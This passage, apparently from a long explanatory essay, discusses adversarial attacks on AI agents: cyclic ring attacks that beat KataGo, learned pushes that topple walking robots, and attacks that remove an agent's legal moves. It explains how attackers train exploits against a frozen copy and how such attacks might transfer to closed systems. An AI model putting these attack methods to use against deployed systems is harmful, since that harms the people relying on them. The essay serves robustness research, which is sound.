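The power grid model's basin may also have complicated edges. After its smallest fatal shock, tiny changes led to different kinds of outage, although the same line always failed first. An attacker who only wants an outage wouldn't need to predict which kind.

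### Which picture fits the agents?

Small basins are the simplest explanation for these failures, but they don't explain all of them. If an agent's basin is small, ordinary variety should often make it fail. That fits KataGo's passing weakness, which even random moves near the edge of the board could exploit when KataGo didn't search. It doesn't fit the runner in You Shall Not Pass, which almost always beat limp and random opponents, or the robot that stayed up in four different push tests.

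For the walking robots, the best explanation is that the edge of the basin lies close by in a few directions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' humanoid controllers withstood nearly all random disturbances but no learned attack within the same limits, and ANYmal fell to a chosen sequence of orientation errors hardly larger than its natural ones. But the adversaries also adjusted their disturbances to the robot's movements, which the random tests didn't do. A test could separate the two effects by recording a series of pushes that made the robot fall, replaying it without adjustment, and then replaying the same forces in shuffled orders. If the original series still made the robot fall and the shuffled versions seldom did, the failures would depend on the particular pattern of pushes.

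Tiny, isolated holes in the basin are a less likely explanation. If the failures came from such holes, small changes to an attack should usually make it stop working. Shi and colleagues' smoothed attacks still toppled the robot, and the attack on the DARPA controller worked both in simulation and on hardware. Pelrine captured rings by hand in many different games against several programs. These failure regions must be wide enough for attacks to vary considerably and still work. Retrained Go programs learned to defend against one kind of ring and then lost to another, which could mean there are many separate failure regions or one large region that retraining covers piece by piece.

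The agents may also fail because they never met these situations in training. That would explain why a failure region exists but not what shape it has, so it fits either a close edge or a patchwork. The evidence for this explanation is strongest in Go, where large rings are rare in self-play and KataGo's judgement improved after its developers added them to its training data. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough, because the random opponent changed the runner's network activity nearly as much as the adversary did but almost never won. The humanoid controllers had trained on disturbances of every allowed type and size, but they lacked practice with the damaging combinations, and there are far too many combinations for a training run to cover.

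One way to look for neglected regions is to change only the starting state. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes such a search for TiZero, a strong policy that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas according to the position of the ball. For each area and each of several reference policies, it keeps the starting position with the highest estimated regret, a measure of how much worse TiZero does than it could have done. It then makes small changes to those positions and keeps any that are worse for TiZero. One failure it found involves the offside rule. Because it keeps weaknesses from all over the pitch, this kind of search can tell one large failure region from several separate ones better than an adversary that refines a single attack.

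### Opponents and changed rules

These measures of a basin assume that the system's dynamics stay the same while its state changes, but an opponent changes the dynamics. The basin therefore depends on the opponent, and $B(\pi, o)$ denotes the positions from which a policy $\pi$ wins against an opponent $o$. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo should beat even the strongest human from an empty board, unless that person uses the ring attack. The empty board is thus in its basin against people who play ordinary Go, but outside its basin against the cyclic adversary, which almost always wins.

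For each opponent $o$, the basin $B(\pi, o)$ is the set of positions from which KataGo, playing policy $\pi$, wins. KataGo would beat every possible opponent only from positions in all of these basins, $\bigcap_o B(\pi, o)$, and the empty board is not one of them.

It is also unclear how to define the volume or the smallest push for opponents. A volume requires a rule for how often each opponent appears, and there is no natural way to choose one. Measuring a push requires a distance between opponents. In Liu and colleagues' partial control, an ordinary opponent follows the attacker's policy on a fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, so the smallest push could be the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the victim usually loses. But this value depends on the attacker, and someone would still have to find the most damaging one.

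A minimal fatal shock is the smallest single change of state that makes a robot fail when nothing disturbs it afterwards. Pushes that respond to the robot's movements keep acting on it and change its dynamics, so the size of the minimal fatal shock overstates how much repeated pushing the robot can withstand.

An attacker can change the game even more directly by removing some of a player's legal moves. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, compared learned and random removal in small games, mostly versions of Leduc poker. The victims were agents trained by self-play. In the table, a decision point is a distinct combination of cards and betting as the victim sees it, and the other figures are the victim's average reward per hand.

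| Decision points | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

The victim's loss under learned removal was 2.2 times its loss under random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times in the largest. Kujur presents this as a trend with game size, but most of the rise came between the first two games, and the ratio was already 4.6 in the game with 389 decision points.

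A learned attacker might do more harm than a random one simply because it removes moves at more decision points. To rule this out, Kujur ran a further test with a simpler learning agent and matched the number of affected points, about 65 on average. The victim lost 2.32 per hand under learned removal and 1.03 under random removal, so the choice of points mattered. In a small grid game where one player chases another, always removing the move "up" had almost no effect on the player being chased, because it took another route. A learned attacker that chose which move to remove in each position lowered that player's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

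The victims and their opponents kept learning with the moves removed, so these figures don't measure how a frozen policy performs without those moves. In one Leduc experiment, the victim's average reward was 0.05 with all its moves available, −0.58 when Kujur removed moves only after training, and −2.65 when training continued with the moves removed. Much of the damage therefore appeared during further training, probably in part because the opponent learned to exploit the victim's reduced choices.

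The learned attacker wasn't always more harmful than a random one. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the victim has six decision points, Kujur limited the number of points where the attacker could remove a move. With a limit of one, the victim lost 0.21 per hand under learned removal and 0.02 under random removal. With a limit of four, it lost 0.28 under learned removal and 0.41 under random removal. The attacker trained without a limit, and Kujur then kept only the removals it had chosen with the greatest confidence, which weren't necessarily the most damaging. More harmful sets of four removals existed, since the random ones did more damage on average.

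## Do the failures show a lack of skill, a lack of robustness or a different goal?

Kujur's victim agents lost partly because an attacker had removed some of their moves. KataGo loses to the ring attack even with every legal move available, often from a position that a novice could win. It may be a worse player than its rating suggests, be a very good player with a weak spot, or have a goal other than winning.

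### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong human players can beat them. It argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the match score counts no matter where that knowledge came from. By that standard, Pelrine, who beat the strongest bot on KGS, was the better player.

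A commenter on the essay objected that Pelrine had carried out a strategy found by a costly training run much like KataGo's own. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still have to learn the ideas and apply them at the board. The essay had originally called Go "unsolved", but the author agreed to drop the word after readers pointed out that a game is solved when perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go.

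When Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues call KataGo superhuman, they mean its average play. The evidence for that is strong. Lantz reports in *go lives* that FineArt, another top program, gives professionals a two-stone head start and still wins about 90% of games. The attackers' 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, described KataGo with search as "near-superhuman", and the 2023 version put "superhuman" in the title. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave now prefers "typically superhuman", and KataGo's creator calls such programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

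Everyone accepts the game results, so the dispute is about the word "superhuman". It is accurate if it means that KataGo beats any person who plays ordinary Go, but not if it means that no person can beat KataGo. The attack also doesn't establish how close KataGo comes to perfect play. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers (2025)* calls programs of this kind superhuman while listing their errors, but it uses a different standard, a proof that answers every possible reply. The study covers 83 solved problems about whether a group lives or dies. People first have to mark out the part of the board that matters, so such proofs are far from covering a whole game.

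### Is the comparison with people fair?

The same commenter imagined an attacker who could play a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. Using that method against Carlsen would hardly count as a fair win. The attack on KataGo had this kind of access, and no human player has faced it, so nobody knows how many weaknesses a person who couldn't learn between games would have. The essay's author expected an attacker to find flaws in Carlsen too, but only ones that another elite grandmaster could exploit. Nobody can run that experiment, but KataGo's flaw is different, since an amateur can exploit it.

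A person who has lost a ring will also watch for the next one, but a frozen network can't learn from its losses and can lose the same way repeatedly. The adversary's 97% win rate is therefore partly a result of freezing. A fairer match would let the network learn between games, as in the continually updated defence that Tseng and colleagues propose. KataGo would probably still adapt far more slowly than a person, since its first repair took several hundred million training steps. Freezing also can't explain the first loss, because a beginner can save the ring without ever having lost one.

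### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness that don't depend on what "superhuman" means.

A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunder that a person would have avoided. To test this, imagine an observer who knows exactly where the program goes wrong and lets a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, choose a few moves at that point. The program fails if people would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The better result must be intentional because some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can block an attack by accident. They stop doing this once they understand the game better.

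The definition also needs to state which opponents are allowed. Otherwise every program would fail, because one could invent an opponent that beats the program but resigns whenever it plays a person.

None of the defended Go programs is human-robust against adversaries that a reasonable amount of computation can train. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could find the right defence virtually 100% of the time. They base this on the positions and did not test it with players, but the defences are simple, such as capturing the group inside the ring.

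This test suits Go better than walking. Nobody could keep ANYmal upright by controlling its joints by hand, so the robot might pass even if an attack made it fall every time.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation with which anyone could train a successful attacker. For a victim $\pi$ and a level $p$, one can write it as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\, C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\},$$

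where $C$ is the adversary's training computation and the adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after using about 5% of the final victim's training computation. At $p = 0.19$, the victim's robustness is therefore at most 5% of its own training cost. A cheaper attack might exist, so experiments can only give upper bounds. If the attacker can copy the victim's weights, the robustness at $p = 0.5$ is zero, because a copy wins half its games without any training.

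Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against their strongest adversaries, none of the defended programs improved fast enough to count as strongly robust. The final victim did fairly well against the atari adversary, since eight times as much search almost stopped the attack. The same victim failed the other two tests, because that adversary took little compute to train and wins by exploiting a blunder that people would avoid.

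### Are circles confined to weak play?

If KataGo is strong on average but weak against one opponent, then a single number can't describe skill in Go. Tony Wang gave an example in the comments under the LessWrong essay. The cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player who won that often against the world's top-rated human would be rated about 3,245, among the best 250 players in the world, but Wang, a weak amateur, beats the adversary.

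Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles should be rare among strong players. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling at each skill level as its width. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again towards perfect play, where style matters less.

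*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that Go contains a very long cycle of strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Two players could each begin by placing stones on their own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. They then look up in an agreed table who should win, and the other player resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Half a Go board can encode about 1,000 bits, which allows a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Noughts and crosses has room for only 47 strategies of this kind.

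The narrowing near the top is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 agents per game, most of them search programs of varying strength. They tested Go only on a three-by-three board, which is too small for a ring around a living group. *JiangJun (2023)* found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with most of the circularity at middle ratings. But neither test included an opponent trained to exploit a particular strong player.

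Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width of the top by sorting strategies into Nash clusters. They compute an equilibrium mixture of all the strategies, put every strategy in that mixture into the top cluster, remove those strategies and repeat the process with the rest. For example, a pool could contain only KataGo, the cyclic adversary and a careful beginner who always beats the adversary. Using the adversary's measured win rate of 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the equilibrium gives each player a weight of about one third. All three therefore belong to the same cluster, although KataGo would beat the beginner every time.

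As Wang and colleagues argue, their result contradicts the expectation that games involving very strong programs are mostly transitive. It may still be consistent with the spinning top, because KataGo may be further from perfect play than its record against people suggests, which would put it in a wider part of the top. Czarnecki and colleagues had already warned that learning algorithms may be more prone to circles than humans are, because an algorithm can settle on a strategy that meets its training target but is still easy to exploit. They cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

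Close results between two agents can hide the same problem in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks (2026)* compares agents that play the battle phase of the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The comparison used only one training run for each defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

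### A concept that almost matches

The LessWrong essay also counts the ring failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that very different learners, including people and neural networks, will arrive at them. Liberties and living groups are basic to Go, which has few other concepts, so the essay's author had felt sure that a strong program would learn them properly.

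KataGo's creator replied that a network could learn either of two simple concepts, the true number of liberties or the running total that goes wrong on rings. The two almost never differ in ordinary games, so a small bias in the network or its training could decide which one it learns. Another commenter saw this as a serious problem for the hypothesis, which implies that a learner should tend to learn the true concept rather than a near copy of it.

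Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. People can understand the adversary's plan in terms of living groups and races to capture, although it could have won through odd moves that nobody could explain. This suggests that the adversary, a second network, had found something close to the human concepts, but it doesn't show that KataGo had those concepts.

The essay left open whether KataGo had one or two faults that more training could fix, or a huge number of them. The later attacks suggest something in between. Most still use rings, which points to one badly learned concept. But Tseng and colleagues gave their program many games in which recognising rings decided the result, and it still learned to recognise them one variant at a time. So a lack of data alone doesn't explain the failure.

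### Certain of winning while losing

A program could also lose because it is pursuing another goal, such as a large territory, regardless of whether it wins. KataGo's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. For most of a typical lost game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate is good evidence of KataGo's goal because the search uses it to choose moves. If KataGo were pursuing another goal, it could play the same losing move with an accurate estimate.

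A second check is to correct the mistake and see what the program does. With enough search, KataGo found the saving move in most of the positions that Pelrine took from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. It played to win once it had better information, as one would expect if it had misjudged the position. The passing attack also fits this explanation, since KataGo passed when its network predicted a win by about 135 points.

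The blindfold test by Gleave and colleagues gives the same kind of evidence for the simulated runner, which still ran to the finish line when it could not observe the adversary.

### What would settle it for the fallen robots?

Walking controllers are harder to interpret because they don't output an estimate of success as they run. Training usually produces one, however, because methods such as proximal policy optimization train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Someone who still had the critic could replay an attack and check whether the predicted reward stayed high until the robot could no longer recover. If it did, that would suggest misjudgement. If the prediction dropped early, the controller may have had no move that would prevent the fall, or may not have been trying to stay up.

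A tester could check whether the robot could still have been saved by stopping the simulation shortly before the fall and searching for joint commands that keep it upright. If none exist, the error came earlier. Otherwise, the tester could replace the false orientation reading with the true one and let the controller continue. If the robot then recovers, the false reading caused the fall. If it still falls, the controller either lacks the skill or has learned a different goal.

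The training reward may itself prefer a fall. Suppose a staggering robot loses 0.1 points per step on average, a fall ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up for another 100 steps then costs

$$0.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

If a robot loses less reward by falling than by continuing to stagger, the reward favours falling. This seems possible, because Shi and colleagues' zero-sum adversary kept the robot staggering instead of toppling it.

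There is no sign that the controllers learned to fall on purpose. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the DARPA controller on the attacks, it stayed up against a new adversary. If the reward was unchanged and had favoured falling, more training on those attacks should have taught the controller to fall. Misjudgement or lack of practice is more likely, but the tests with the critic and the corrected readings would give more direct evidence.

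### Does such an agent still fit Flint's definition?

An agent that fails under attack can still be part of an optimizing system as Flint defines it in *The ground of optimization*, one that tends towards a small set of outcomes from a larger basin of starting states despite perturbations. Flint writes that every basin has limits, and that even a robust system stops reaching its target beyond them. In his example, a system in which a robot moves a vase may cope with many changes to the vase and its surroundings, yet small changes to the robot itself can disable it. The walking robots are similar, because a false orientation reading interferes with the part of the system that does the correcting.

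Flint, however, applies the definition to whole systems, not to the agent inside them. The same KataGo network is part of one system that tends towards a win, when the opponent plays ordinary Go, and part of another that tends towards a captured ring. The definition covers only where each system ends up, so it can't be used to determine whether KataGo misjudged the ring or had the goal of losing it. Evidence on that question has to come from the agent's estimates and from how it responds to better information.

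### How far do the results reach?

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes (2023)*, the attackers' summary for a wider audience, disputes the assumption that AI systems outgrow such weaknesses as they become more capable. KataGo is enough to show that this doesn't always happen, but capability can still help, since KataGo becomes harder to beat as it searches more.

Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo should have been a hard target, so its failure suggests that many other systems are vulnerable. They warn of similar failures in automated trading and self-driving cars, but acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable and recommend attacking strong programs in other games. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as an easy case to defend, so if robustness can't be achieved there, they expect it to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

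The argument depends on whether Go is an easy case. An open-ended system accepts many more kinds of input than a Go program, which supports the view that Go is easier. But a single bad reply can lose a game of Go, while many other tasks allow time to correct a mistake. The fine-tuned DARPA controller withstood a new attack within its limits, which is a reason not to assume that every repair fails as KataGo's did. Kujur found brittle agents across five learning algorithms and seven environments, so the problem isn't confined to programs trained like KataGo. The environments were small games, though, and the attacker could remove moves, which an ordinary opponent can't do.

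The attackers also had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on for as long as they liked. A company that runs its system on its own servers can limit how often people query it, look for repeated probing and change the model. These defences help less if similar systems share a weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers could develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one, much as Pelrine did with the bot on KGS.

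Neither team tested a trading system, a car or a chatbot. Ordinary use may not expose such flaws for years. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before the trained adversaries did.
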